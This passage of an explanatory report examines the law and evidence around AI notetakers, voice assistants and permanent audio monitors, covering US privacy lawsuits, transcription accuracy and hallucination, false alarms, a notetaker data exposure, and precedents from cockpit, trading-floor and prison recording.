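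Rakoff relied heavily on the Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit agency, had misleadingly marked people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court let people sue if TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses, but not otherwise, because a mistake in a file that nobody outside the company sees causes no concrete harm. This resembles Posner's reasoning, but the Court was comparing the mistake to defamation, which requires an audience, whereas intrusion upon seclusion doesn't. In *Hamberger v. Eastman* (1964), a New Hampshire landlord had allegedly hidden a listening device in a couple's bedroom, and the state's highest court let them sue although they didn't allege that anyone had listened. Federal courts now look for historical parallels, so the case is a useful precedent for people secretly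 recorded by a machine.

*Popa* could still keep claims about mundane conversations out of federal court. In *Flanagan*, the Supreme Court of California held that a call can be confidential whatever its subject. But in *Popa*, the Ninth Circuit considered what kind of information the software had collected when it decided standing. If a notetaker recorded someone's call about bus times, that person could therefore have a good claim under California law but no standing to bring it in federal court.

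The users who sued Google over Gemini, in *Thele v. Google*, lost at an earlier step. They alleged that Gemini "could have" gleaned financial, medical or employment details but didn't say which details it had gleaned, and Judge Noel Wise held in July 2026 that this wasn't enough. According to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026), the judge noted that the users hadn't seen signs that their data was used, such as targeted advertisements or personalised suggestions. The lawyer Vivian Wen explains that Wise also refused to consider an order against future tracking, because users could remove the risk by switching the feature off.

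Account holders can change their own Gemini settings, but a guest on a Meet call can't change the host's. The requirement to name what Gemini accessed is also hard to meet, because only Google can see what its software has read. An injury is harder to show when an AI listener leaves little trace.

*The Collapse of Capability Theory* predicts that *Popa* will conflict with the capability test. It argues that plaintiffs can't rely on the test in federal court if the mere ability to misuse data isn't an injury. This seems too pessimistic for plaintiffs who sue over phone calls. In *Ambriz*, Google's software had allegedly already transcribed the calls, and only the training was hypothetical. The transcription can be the injury, while the capability test decides whether Google counts as an outsider. Judge Jenkins found in *Lisota* that secret transcription was enough of an injury for standing,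 and the judge in the Otter case also wasn't persuaded by the argument that nobody had been injured.

Plaintiffs can also sue in state court, where standing rules can be less strict. Bleicher and Landis think this is probably why the woman who sued SoundHound over her Chipotle call made no federal claim.

### Devices that wait for a trigger word

Phones, smart speakers and smart glasses must listen continuously to detect their trigger word. They usually analyse a few moments of sound on the device itself, and they send a recording to the company only after detecting the word. The lawsuits over these products concern cases where the device responds to something else.

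In *Lopez v. Apple*, filed in 2019, Siri users alleged that Apple's devices had recorded them without anyone saying "Hey, Siri" or pressing a button. They also said they hadn't known that people, as well as software, were involved, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case* (2025). Apple settled for $95 million. The plaintiffs' lawyers had estimated that losing at trial could cost it about $1.5 billion, Fortune (2025) reports. Users could claim for up to five devices if Siri had activated accidentally during a private conversation between September 2014 and the end of 2024. Payments averaged about $8 per device, according to Particle.news' *Apple Sends Siri Settlement Payments as Google Seeks Approval*. Google agreed to pay $68 million over similar claims about Google Assistant, and was still awaiting court approval when Apple's payments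 went out. Neither settlement decided whether accidental recording breaks the law.

*Subia v. Meta Platforms*, a complaint over Meta's glasses, was filed in a federal court in California on 19 October 2026. Levine (2026), in *Meta AI Glasses Lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiff bought a pair in Sacramento in January and wore them every day. He alleges that they recorded his conversations with family, friends, doctors and financial institutions when he hadn't said "Hey Meta". The complaint doesn't explain why, but cites owners who said the recording light had begun to switch on unexpectedly after a software update. Six days before the filing, Meta had responded to such reports by saying that the issue "has been resolved", according to Keverenge (2026), in *Big surprise*.

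This plaintiff is in a stronger position than the Gemini users because he says the conversations appear in his account's voice log, so he can name what the glasses captured. The complaint also quotes Meta's help page, according to which trained reviewers may process stored voice interactions. A judge could therefore find an injury without deciding whether listening by software alone is enough.

Meta's best defence may be that it never meant to record these conversations, since both the Wiretap Act and section 632 of CIPA apply only to intentional conduct. That defence works for a fault Meta doesn't know about, but it becomes less convincing if customers report the fault and Meta leaves it in place. Meta could also point to its *AI Glasses Legal* terms, which explain that some commands work without the trigger word, such as "pause music" while music is playing. A customer who reads that might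 expect the glasses to listen for a few extra phrases, but not to keep a recording of a conversation with a doctor.

The proposed class includes only people who bought the glasses. The doctor never accepted Meta's terms and so is arguably in a better legal position, but has no voice log to check and may never find out about the recording.

### Ten seconds of sound

Suppose a clinic in Sacramento puts a listening device on the wall of its reception area to protect staff from violent visitors. The device stores ten seconds of sound at a time, and a model on the device analyses each stretch before new sound replaces it. If the model detects a threat, the device sends security staff a message such as "Threat of violence, reception, 14:32", with no audio or transcript. In an eight-hour day, the model analyses 2,880 stretches. If two of them trigger alerts, the device sends no information about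 more than 99.9 per cent of the sound.

Posner's argument fits this kind of machine best. Whether the machine intercepts anything under the federal Wiretap Act seems to be an open question. The model has to work out what people mean, so in the ordinary sense it acquires the contents of their conversations, and the Act sets no minimum duration for an acquisition. The clinic can reply that the Act prohibits people from acquiring contents, and that nobody at the clinic acquires the words the device deletes.

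That reply is weaker for the alerts, since the clinic learns something from each one about what a person said. But someone who shouts a threat across a reception desk can hardly expect that nobody is listening. The clinic therefore learns mostly about unprotected speech, and nothing about the quiet conversations that the Act does protect. Its legal position would be weaker if the device also flagged whispered remarks, and much stronger if the device reacted only to breaking glass, because the model wouldn't need to recognize any words.

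If a court did find an interception, the receptionist's consent wouldn't cover two patients talking to each other.

California's section 632 is a bigger risk because it requires everyone's consent. The clinic would have to argue that a ten-second copy is not a recording. The court in *Ribas* expressly included mechanical listeners, so the absence of a human listener is unlikely to be a full defense. A clear sign at the door would help more. Patients who have read it can't reasonably expect that nothing is listening, so their conversations are probably not confidential.

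The vendor is fairly safe as long as it never receives the audio. Under the extension test, it has only supplied a tool. Under the capability test, a plaintiff could argue that the vendor is able to use the conversations if it can install an update that makes the device upload them. To avoid this argument, the vendor could let the clinic block updates. Asking for sample clips to improve the model would also create risk, because the vendor would then be receiving patients' words.

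If the clinic were in Munich, the GDPR would apply even to the sound that the device deletes, at least where the clinic could recognise the speakers, such as its own receptionists. The clinic would need a legal basis, a notice and probably an impact assessment. It would also need the agreement of its works council, if it had one, since the time and place of an alert show who was on duty. The device's design would make the other requirements much easier to meet. Protecting staff from violence is a definite purpose, ten seconds is about as short as storage can get, and a patient who asked for a copy of their data would be entitled to an alert at most. This device perhaps has the best chance of passing the test of necessity and proportionality among the sound recorders an employer might install.

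Much depends on what triggers an alert. If the clinic's managers added "complaints about management" to the list, they could use the device to spy on staff, even though it would still delete everything after ten seconds. In the United States, that could also breach the employees' right to organise. An alert for an angry tone of voice raises a different problem because the device would analyse the receptionists' voices too. The EU's ban on inferring workers' emotions has an exception for safety, but California's AB 1883 may not. The clinic could avoid this problem by detecting volume or particular threats instead of anger.

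Deletion also makes the device hard to check. A patient who suspected that it was keeping more than ten seconds would have no transcript or voice log to show a court, and under *Thele* a federal judge would probably dismiss the case. In Europe the patient could complain to a data protection authority, which can inspect the device without proof of harm. Wherever it is, the clinic could log every alert, every change to the list of triggers and every software update without keeping anything the patients said. An outside expert could use that log to test whether the device works as the sign describes.

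## What is known about benefits, errors, leaks and effects on speakers

How well AI listeners work matters to the law as well as to buyers, because a monitor that doesn't work can hardly be necessary. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have run randomised trials of AI scribes, which draft the record of a visit from the conversation between doctor and patient. Nobody seems to have run such trials of ordinary office notetakers or permanent monitors.

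### Time saved in clinics

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial, begun in November 2024, that randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or no scribe. Nabla users cut the time they spent writing notes by 9.5 per cent compared with doctors who had no scribe. DAX users cut it by 1.7 per cent, which could easily be chance. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the saving per recorded visit may have been larger. Burnout scores improved with both products, but these came from surveys of doctors who knew whether they had a scribe.

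A second trial gave 66 clinicians in Wisconsin a scribe made by Abridge in three waves, with those still waiting as the comparison group. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report that clinicians saved about 20 minutes (0.34 hours) a day on notes, after excluding a few extreme observations. An apparent cut in work outside office hours was no longer significant once they excluded extreme observations from that measure too. According to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, the clinicians were also less exhausted, but their sense of professional fulfilment didn't rise significantly.

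A much larger study without random assignment found something similar when it compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted AI scribes at five US institutions with 6,772 who didn't. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that the adopters saved 16 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours. Only 577 of the adopters were known to use the scribe for at least half their notes, according to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*.

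Larger estimates of time saved rest on weaker methods. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026) estimated a time saving of 35 to 41 per cent at a Melbourne hospital, but they calculated it from average typing and reading speeds and did not time anyone. Only 20 of the 63 doctors with access used the tool.

Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, pooled the studies that used validated measures of workload or burnout. Clinicians with AI scribes had about half the odds of burnout, but this result comes from three studies of volunteers who adopted early, and Gong and colleagues rate the evidence as low in certainty.

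Saving doctors fifteen or twenty minutes a day is a real benefit, but it only partly carries over to offices, because doctors must write a note after every visit while many meetings need no record.

The evidence for monitoring staff is thinner. *The Invisible Eye?*, which reports two field studies, found that call quality was better when employees were assessed at shorter intervals. This supports frequent checks, but it doesn't show that a company needs to score every call, as Co-op Legal Services does. There seems to be no published trial of whether microphones that listen for threats prevent violence.

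### What the drafts get wrong

Doctors in the trial of DAX and Nabla said that they noticed clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". They could only report the errors they caught.

Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to former members of the US armed forces, recorded five simulated visits with actors as patients and had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from the recordings. Thirty raters then scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). In a case of back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes averaged 20.3. Federal Practitioner reports that the gaps were especially wide where there was background noise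 or the speaker wore a mask.

The comparison is a little unfair to the scribes because the clinicians weren't writing at the end of a busy day, and the raters saw raw drafts, not the notes that doctors would have corrected and signed. Contract terms stopped the researchers from interpreting the results for particular vendors, so a hospital can't use the study to choose a product.

The most common error is omission. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors checked 356 of their own drafts and found omissions in 18 per cent and invented content in 11.5 per cent. They rated most of the errors mild to moderate. In Melbourne, doctors made 872 additions to drafts, and 722 of these (83 per cent) concerned things the software had transcribed but left out of the note. A reader can easily miss an omission because a note with a gap still reads smoothly.

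Meeting summaries have similar problems. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, built at Microsoft, that searches for natural questions an assistant will answer badly. In a test on 20 meeting transcripts, GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2 per cent of the program's questions and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on 15.3 per cent. Over 60 per cent of the failures were overconfident paraphrases, unjustified quantities or remarks attributed to the wrong speaker. The program looked for hard questions, so ordinary users would see fewer errors, and newer models probably do better. But a remark attributed to the wrong person can do a lot of damage in a disciplinary file.

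### Accents, names and words nobody said

Transcription software makes more mistakes with some speakers than with others. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, misses or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set they compared standard American or southern British English with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap in error rate ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese-accented English. The gap narrowed significantly over the period in only two of the eight sets.

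Picking the least accurately transcribed accent in each set makes the gaps between accents look large, and most recordings were of people reading aloud. But some of the latest models had gaps of about 20 points on unscripted speech, which is closer to how people talk in meetings. If an employer grades calls from transcripts, some staff will therefore lose marks for their accent.

*OSynth* (2026), a test of how well software understands meetings, found that mistakes were also mainly in the words that matter most, such as names, numbers, dates and technical terms. Software did better on names when it had voice samples from each speaker and workplace material such as member lists, emails and slides. Giving a notetaker more personal data is therefore the obvious way to make it more accurate, but European law discourages this.

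Some speech recognisers also transcribe words that nobody said. The best-known case is Whisper, which OpenAI released publicly in 2022. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) describes the 2024 study that drew attention to the problem. Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research archive on the language disorder aphasia, through Whisper. About 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that weren't in the audio, and 38 per cent of those were harmful, for example because they described violence. Invented text was more likely when speakers paused for longer.

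The problem has continued since that study. Zolkepli tested a later version, Whisper large-v3, and it produced words for 61.9 per cent of 42 clips of an empty room and 97 per cent of 600 music clips. These figures are for the model alone. Products often add a filter that discards silence before transcription, which helps. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that several other recent recognisers produced text for at least a quarter of the files in a set of pure noise.

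Training a model to output nothing during silence can make it miss real speech. One Malay version of Whisper produced words for only 16.7 per cent of the silent clips, but it recovered just 41.1 per cent of spoken phrases, against 69.8 per cent for Whisper large-v3. Zolkepli's own retrained model did better on both measures, producing words for 2.4 per cent of the silent clips, or one clip in 42. It still produced words for nearly half of a set of real recordings without voices.

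Invented text matters more for a permanent monitor than for a notetaker, because meetings are mostly speech, while a monitor also records long silences, such as an office at night. If a monitor with no filter used the retrained model to transcribe 16 silent hours in 30-second stretches, an error rate of 2.4 per cent would produce invented text about 46 times a night. That rate is uncertain because it comes from one error in 42 clips, but even at a tenth of it, the monitor would add words that no one had spoken to the record every night.

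### A hundred false alarms a day

Most alerts from even an accurate threat detector would be false, because real threats are so rare. In a hypothetical example, a company's monitor analyses 10,000 conversations a day, and one conversation in 100,000 contains a real threat. The monitor catches every threat but also flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations. It would raise about 1,000 false alerts for every real threat.

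- Real threats: 10,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1 a day, or one every ten days.
- False alarms: 1 per cent of about 10,000 = 100 a day.

Security staff would therefore check about 1,000 harmless conversations for each real threat. At five minutes each, checking the daily alarms would take one person more than eight hours. After a few weeks that person would probably stop taking them seriously, which would undo much of the benefit of perfect detection. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be a thousand times lower, at 0.001 per cent.

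About 36,500 times a year, a false alarm also leads someone to read or hear a private conversation that had nothing wrong with it. Whether machine screening protects privacy, as Posner argued, therefore depends largely on the false-alarm rate.

The false alarms might also be spread unevenly among speakers. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 conversations involve people whose accents the software handles badly, and that it wrongly flags 3 per cent of those and 0.5 per cent of the rest. The total is still 100 a day, but 60 of them come from a fifth of the conversations.

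A larger share of alarms is correct when the software looks for something common. If one customer call in 50 leaves out a legally required warning, the same software would flag 200 real omissions and 98 false ones, so about two in three alarms would be correct. The factual case for compliance monitoring is therefore stronger than for threat detection, although a company could check a random sample of calls to learn how often its staff forget the warning.

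### The tl;dv flaw

*tl;dv (Too Lazy; Didn't Validate)* (BobDaHacker, 4 August 2026) describes a security hole in tl;dv, a notetaker with more than two million users that joins calls as a bot. Anyone who signed up could query a database holding 181,874 meeting records from 84,312 users. Each record gave the creator's email address, the time, and the identifier needed to join the call. About 1,000 of the calls were live at any moment.

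The researcher used two of the identifiers. One led to a Malaysian Ministry of Education call with more than 157 participants, and the other to a group of US university students planning an app. The database included government users from 23 countries.

Recordings and transcripts were private by default, and the flaw didn't expose the private ones. But when the researcher checked 27,334 of the meetings, more than 1,000 were public. If the same share of the rest were public, the total would be over 6,600.

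tl;dv disputes parts of this account. It says that only users who had deliberately switched on public sharing had their content exposed, and that the intruder got into live calls because an organiser admitted an unfamiliar name. Both points may be true, but they don't help the other people on those calls. A guest doesn't control the account holder's sharing setting, and an organiser with 157 participants can hardly check every name.

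The two sides also disagree about how long the security hole stayed open. BobDaHacker reported it on 28 January and told a contact at the company in February, March and July that it still worked. tl;dv says that there were two flaws in the same part of its system, and that it closed the first months earlier and the second within 24 hours of discovering it. It offers customers a signed statement from its outside testers. Both accounts could be partly right if the first repair closed one route to the data and left another open. The difference matters little to users, since a stranger could get at their records in January and again in the summer. The company's technology chief has apologised for not keeping the researcher informed.

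This case shows that a vendor can advertise security certificates and GDPR compliance while a flaw lets strangers join its customers' meetings, though one flaw can't establish how often notetaker companies leak. It also shows that a leak can do harm without including any audio, because a list of who met whom, and when, can reveal a merger or a job interview. A similar flaw in a permanent monitor could be worse. If it exposed the live sound from a room, the people there would have no participant list in which to notice the intruder.

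### How people respond to monitoring

Many studies have measured how employees react to electronic monitoring, but mostly to cameras and computer tracking rather than software that analyses speech. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined these studies in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* and found slightly lower job satisfaction and slightly higher stress among monitored workers. The correlations were about 0.1, which means monitoring explains roughly 1 per cent of the differences between people. Monitored workers performed no better on average and broke rules slightly more often.

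Average effects can hide large differences between monitoring systems. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues found that workers had better attitudes where employers monitored openly and less invasively, and that monitoring without an explicit purpose did not improve performance. Stress rose whatever the type of monitoring. These results support the European rules, which require a definite purpose, more than a law like New York's, which requires only notice.

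People may mind having their speech recorded more than some other forms of monitoring. Jeske and Santuzzi (2015), in *Monitoring what and how*, surveyed 190 students with jobs and found that close monitoring, including phone recording, was associated with lower satisfaction and weaker commitment to the employer. The survey can't rule out that unpleasant employers both monitor more and have unhappier staff.

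Researchers have done little to measure whether people speak less freely in front of an AI listener, as the case for all-party consent assumes. The closest evidence, from the Wisconsin trial, suggests the opposite. Twenty interviewed patients described their doctors as more attentive and the conversation as more open, because the doctor spent less time at the computer. However, the researchers had invited 856 people, and patients who disliked the scribe had little reason to volunteer.

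In the same trial 99.92 per cent of patients agreed to the recording and only 22 declined. Nearly everyone could have been comfortable with it, or few people may want to say no to a doctor who is about to examine them. European authorities have the same worry about employees. Patients also benefit from a better note, whereas an employee whose calls are scored may get only the score, so results from clinics probably overstate how welcome AI listeners would be at work.

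### Transcripts in court

An accurate transcript can also cause trouble for the people in it. Each side in a US civil lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, including transcripts. Meetings used to leave only brief minutes and people's memories, but a notetaker also records jokes and half-formed ideas. Corporate lawyers have begun removing notetakers before meetings start, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026), which cites *The New York Times*.

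Deleting transcripts on a schedule helps only partly, because a company that expects a lawsuit must keep any that may be relevant, even if its policy is to delete them after 90 days. A company whose AI agent listens continuously might have to keep months of office conversation because one employee has threatened to sue.

An employee whose manager bullied them in a recorded meeting can demand the transcript, which is the same benefit that supporters of one-party consent claim for secret recording. But the employer holds the transcript, knows what is in it first, and may no longer have the audio to check it against. An illegal recording may be useless, because the Wiretap Act and California's section 632 generally keep unlawfully intercepted phone calls and conversations out of court.

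Conversations with lawyers raise a separate problem. Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice, but the client can lose it by sharing them with outsiders. In February 2026 Judge Rakoff, who also wrote the *Popa* opinion, considered a related question in *United States v. Heppner*, a New York case. Bradley Heppner, an executive facing criminal fraud charges, had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare documents about his defence and later gave them to his lawyers. Rakoff held that the documents weren't privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner couldn't expect confidentiality. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect what users typed and disclose it to others, including the authorities. The separate protection for lawyers' preparatory work didn't apply either, since Heppner's lawyers hadn't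 asked him to use Claude.

The ruling doesn't directly cover notetakers. Heppner was talking to software, whereas a notetaker captures an already privileged conversation with a real lawyer. Lawyers also use email providers and interpreters without losing privilege, and a notetaker company seems similar if it must keep the conversation confidential and may not use it for its own purposes. Rakoff's reliance on the privacy policy is worrying for users of free notetakers. If a vendor's terms let it train on transcripts or share them, the other side in a lawsuit can argue that nobody on the call could expect confidentiality.

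A client who starts a notetaker on a call with a lawyer at least makes a choice, and the lawyer can object. If a company has a permanent monitor, its lawyer might stop at someone's desk to discuss a complaint without thinking about the microphone. The company would then have to argue that the conversation was confidential even though it had installed the device that sent the recording to a vendor. The simplest protection is to keep such monitors out of any room where people take legal advice and to give staff an easy way to switch them off elsewhere.

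## Where permanent recording is already required or allowed

Pilots, traders and prisoners have been under permanent recording for decades. In each case the authorities accepted the recording and tried to limit how the recordings could be used. How well those limits have held helps show whether an office could accept a permanent monitor on similar terms.

### Cockpit voice recorders

In 1964 the US aviation regulator, now the FAA, ordered airlines to fit voice recorders in large turbine aircraft and some piston ones. Other instruments recorded what the aircraft did, but investigators also wanted to know what the crew had noticed and how they had responded. The microphones pick up whatever the crew say, along with radio calls, alarms and engine noise, from power-up to power-down.

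ALPA, the largest US pilots' union, worried from the start that airlines and the regulator would use cockpit voice recordings against pilots. ALPA's *Cockpit Image Recorders Not Needed Or Wanted* (2004) recounts that the union asked for a ban on public release and on any use except accident investigation. The FAA granted part of this request in *Installation of Cockpit Voice Recorders in Large Airplanes* (1964). It agreed not to use recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences, but noted that it could not bind the courts. The rule did not stop airlines from disciplining their own crews.

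Early recorders also kept only the last 30 minutes. A crew that landed safely had little reason to worry about what they had said, because the next flight would record over it.

WNYC's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* recounts that in 1988 the crew of Delta flight 1141 joked before take-off about the flight attendants' dating habits, so that the jokes would be on the recorder if they crashed. They crashed moments later because they had not set the wing flaps and slats properly. The evening news played the tape. Pilots were furious, and their union, ALPA, pressed for a law, which Congress passed in 1990.

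Under that law, now in Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, may not release cockpit audio but must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. Someone suing over a crash can obtain the recording only if a judge first reviews it in private and decides that a fair trial requires it. The judge must then keep the recording under seal and restrict its use to that case, whereas an office transcript has no comparable protection.

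The main gap in the 1990 law is that it doesn't stop airlines from using recordings to discipline pilots. ALPA noted in 2004 that only some union contracts did. The law doesn't keep recordings out of criminal trials either. A 2010 Senate bill would have let airlines monitor the recordings, and ALPA argued that managers would judge conversations out of context, according to Safety+Health's *Pilots association opposes monitoring of flight recorders*. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, wants crews to keep a button that erases the recording, and complains that airline staff have listened to crews for internal purposes. Some pilots in New Zealand had a contract term meant to keep recorders out of their company's aircraft. TAIC, the country's accident investigator, recommended renegotiating the contract to remove that term.

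### From two hours to 25

US rules later required two hours of recording, which is still too short if an aircraft keeps flying after a near miss. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and flew over two aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the crew's conversation. The NTSB listed 14 cases of overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018, and at least 14 more by early 2024.

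The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raises the minimum recording time to 25 hours for newly built aircraft, with later deadlines for smaller ones. Congress had already required this for large airliners built after May 2025, and gave airlines until 2030 to refit existing ones. A longer recording helps only if someone saves it. The recording from Alaska Airlines flight 1282, which lost a panel in flight in January 2024, was overwritten because nobody secured it. Godlewski (2026) reports in *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* that losing the recording prompted a new safety alert.

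Of the 114 submissions on the proposal, 37 raised privacy. Some pilots objected, fairly, that the recorder would now hold audio from earlier flights unrelated to the incident. If an aircraft is powered up for 12 hours a day, a 25-hour recording covers about two days of conversation, probably from several crews. The Teamsters union also feared that pilots would censor themselves, which could cause accidents because crews need to speak up when something looks wrong.

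According to JDA Solutions' *In PRAISE of ALPA's positive contribution to the 25 hour CVR proposal*, ALPA was willing to accept 25-hour cockpit voice recorders if the NTSB kept the recording, the copy returned to the airline was permanently erased, and no federal agency or employer could use the recording for discipline. The FAA didn't add these protections. It replied that it has no authority over how an airline uses a returned recorder, and that pilots should take their concerns to the airlines.

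The new rule weakens the protection that pilots got from automatic erasure and puts nothing in its place. The recording loop was short mainly because 1960s recorders could hold little, not to protect privacy. Once storage became cheap, it was easy to argue for keeping more, since the extra 23 hours cost at most about $5,200 per aircraft. An employer who promises that a monitor keeps only ten seconds of sound could face the same pressure to keep more after the first incident that the ten seconds missed.

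The ban on releasing audio has lasted better. ALPA credited the 1990 law with keeping recordings of US domestic accidents off the news, although it could not do the same for accidents abroad. In May 2026, however, the NTSB accidentally let some audio out through spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a sound. It had published them to help identify a ringing noise while investigating the crash of UPS flight 2976, which killed 15 people. Scott Manley, an engineer and YouTuber, suggested online that someone could turn the pictures back into audio. One man did it with AI coding tools in about ten minutes, according to WNYC, and others posted their own versions. The NTSB announced in its *Docket Status* notice that it had taken its whole public archive offline while it looked for a solution, and it later restored most of the files. The agency had followed the rule as people understood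 it, but the spectrograms, which had seemed harmless, contained enough information to recreate the audio.

### Recorded lines in finance

Since 2018 the EU's main law on investment services, MiFID II, has required firms to record phone calls about their own trading and their clients' orders. Article 16(7) also covers calls that were meant to lead to a deal but didn't. A firm can't know in advance which calls those will be, so the practical course is to record every call on a trading desk's lines. The UK kept the requirement after leaving the EU. The recordings help regulators investigate insider dealing and market manipulation, and help settle disputes about what a client ordered.

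A firm must tell clients about the recording once, before it serves them by phone. It keeps the recordings for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks, and must give clients a copy of their own calls on request. Compliance staff may listen to the recordings, and the firm must check them periodically, in proportion to the risk.

Under the GDPR, this legal duty removes the need for consent and for most of the argument about necessity, but only for the calls it covers. A bank that put a microphone in its canteen would still have to justify it under the ordinary proportionality test. MiFID II also allows written minutes instead of a recording for face-to-face client meetings, even though people may well discuss orders there.

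For most of this history, compliance staff played back only a sample of recorded calls, or looked up a particular one after a complaint. Speech recognition has made it practical to transcribe every call and search for suspicious phrases, such as a request to continue the conversation on a mobile. Software may now check all of a trader's calls, with no change in the notice or the law. A bank can defend this more easily than most employers could, because market abuse is hard to spot in a small sample. But if the software also judged from a trader's voice whether they sounded nervous, it would probably break the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work.

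The recording rules have failed when people moved to channels that nobody records. In 2023 Ofgem, the British energy regulator, fined Morgan Stanley £5.4 million under similar rules for energy markets, because traders had discussed deals over WhatsApp on their own phones. Firms therefore have to restrict private phones as well, so a duty to record some conversations tends to lead to control over others.

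Recordings also become public. In 2013 the *Irish Independent* published calls from the internal phone system of Anglo Irish Bank, whose collapse had cost Irish taxpayers a huge amount of money. In one call, from 2008, executives laughed about how they had arrived at the €7 billion they were asking the authorities for. The public arguably deserved to hear that, but as with the Delta broadcast, people had got used to a recorder that was there for one reason, and then their conversations were made public.

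### Prison telephones

US prisons and jails record most calls that prisoners make, to detect smuggling, escapes, threats to witnesses and other crimes. Usually a sign by the phone tells the prisoner about the recording, and a recorded message tells the person who answers. Courts generally treat a prisoner who goes ahead with the call after that as having consented, even though the prisoner and the person called can avoid being recorded only by giving up the call.

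Prison staff may listen to prisoners' calls, and police and prosecutors can often get the recordings. Retention varies by prison system and contract. The one firm exception is for calls to lawyers. In federal prisons, staff may not monitor a properly placed call to a lawyer, and the warden has to tell prisoners how to arrange one. Elsewhere, the exception often applies only if the lawyer's number is on a list.

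In 2015 *The Intercept* reported that a hacker had given it more than 70 million records of calls handled by Securus, one of the largest prison phone companies, with links to recordings. The records included at least 14,000 calls between prisoners and lawyers. Aaron Hernandez, a former American football star awaiting trial, sued Securus over the security of his calls. The Prison Policy Initiative cited his case as a warning about privacy. Insiders can be a bigger problem than hackers. In 2019 a federal judge in Kansas found that prosecutors had deliberately collected and used recordings of detainees' calls with their lawyers.

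Prisons were early to use AI on speech. The Marshall Project (2025) describes Verus, a tool LeoTech began selling in 2017, which transcribes calls and flags keywords for staff. During the pandemic, at least three states used it to listen for mentions of coronavirus to try to track outbreaks. This was a decent aim, but it had nothing to do with the crimes that had justified the recording. The company, now called LEO Technologies, has since started selling software that identifies speakers, partly to catch prisoners using someone else's account. It promises that qualified people review every finding, but it also offers on its product page to identify people "even when they don't want to be identified", according to The Next Web's *A new AI listens to every prison call*.

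Securus trained a model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons. Its president, Kevin Elder, said the tool could help staff notice when prisoners were contemplating a crime. Scripps News reports that the model can monitor communications as they happen and had been in early use for about a year. It flags conversations, and human agents then decide whether to act.

Prison Phone Justice, which campaigns on prison phone services, points out that prisoners know about the recording but probably not about the training. The woman suing SoundHound over her call to Chipotle makes a similar argument, though she could have ordered from another restaurant. The project also had seven years of stored calls to train on. People who accepted recording as a condition of phoning home in the first of those years could hardly have guessed that their calls would be used this way.

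### What the three have in common

In all three arrangements, a public authority has set a specific purpose for the recording, which is to establish something that is hard to establish any other way. The recorder is tied to a place or phone line that people use in a particular role, so a pilot can still complain about the airline in the crew room and a trader can phone home from the street. Even a prisoner is supposed to have an unmonitored line to a lawyer. Everyone recorded is told about it or has every reason to know.

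These systems differ much more in how the recordings are used. The cockpit rules have kept recordings close to their original purpose, most likely because the NTSB investigates crashes, doesn't employ the pilots or sell anything, and so has no interest in the gossip it hears. Prison recordings have drifted furthest from their original purpose, and the people who hold them also want to use them to win cases or build products. Within aviation, the unions' complaints fit this explanation, since they are mostly about the airlines, which employ the pilots, and hardly ever about the NTSB.

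Limits on use can therefore make permanent recording tolerable, at least when a statute backs them and an outsider with no stake in the contents holds the recording. Without those conditions, such limits have a poor track record.

### Why an office is different

When an office project fails, there are emails and documents to read, and the people involved are normally alive to answer questions, as they may not be after a plane crash. The employer also owns the recorder and has the most interest in what employees say, so its position is initially closer to the airline's than to the NTSB's. Notice rules don't change that, because they mostly let the employer decide how to use the recordings.

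Office talk is also harder to limit to work than cockpit talk. Airlines in the United States already ban idle conversation during take-off and landing, while people in an open-plan office mix work with private talk all day. Most office workers also lack a union like ALPA, the pilots' union, which took from 1963 to 1990 to get Congress to protect cockpit tapes properly and still didn't get everything it asked for.

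A cockpit recorder is tolerable partly because almost nobody ever hears the recordings. An AI monitor that summarises the day or scores each conversation routinely analyses what people say, so the comparison with the cockpit has weakened as finance and prisons have moved closer to that kind of monitoring.

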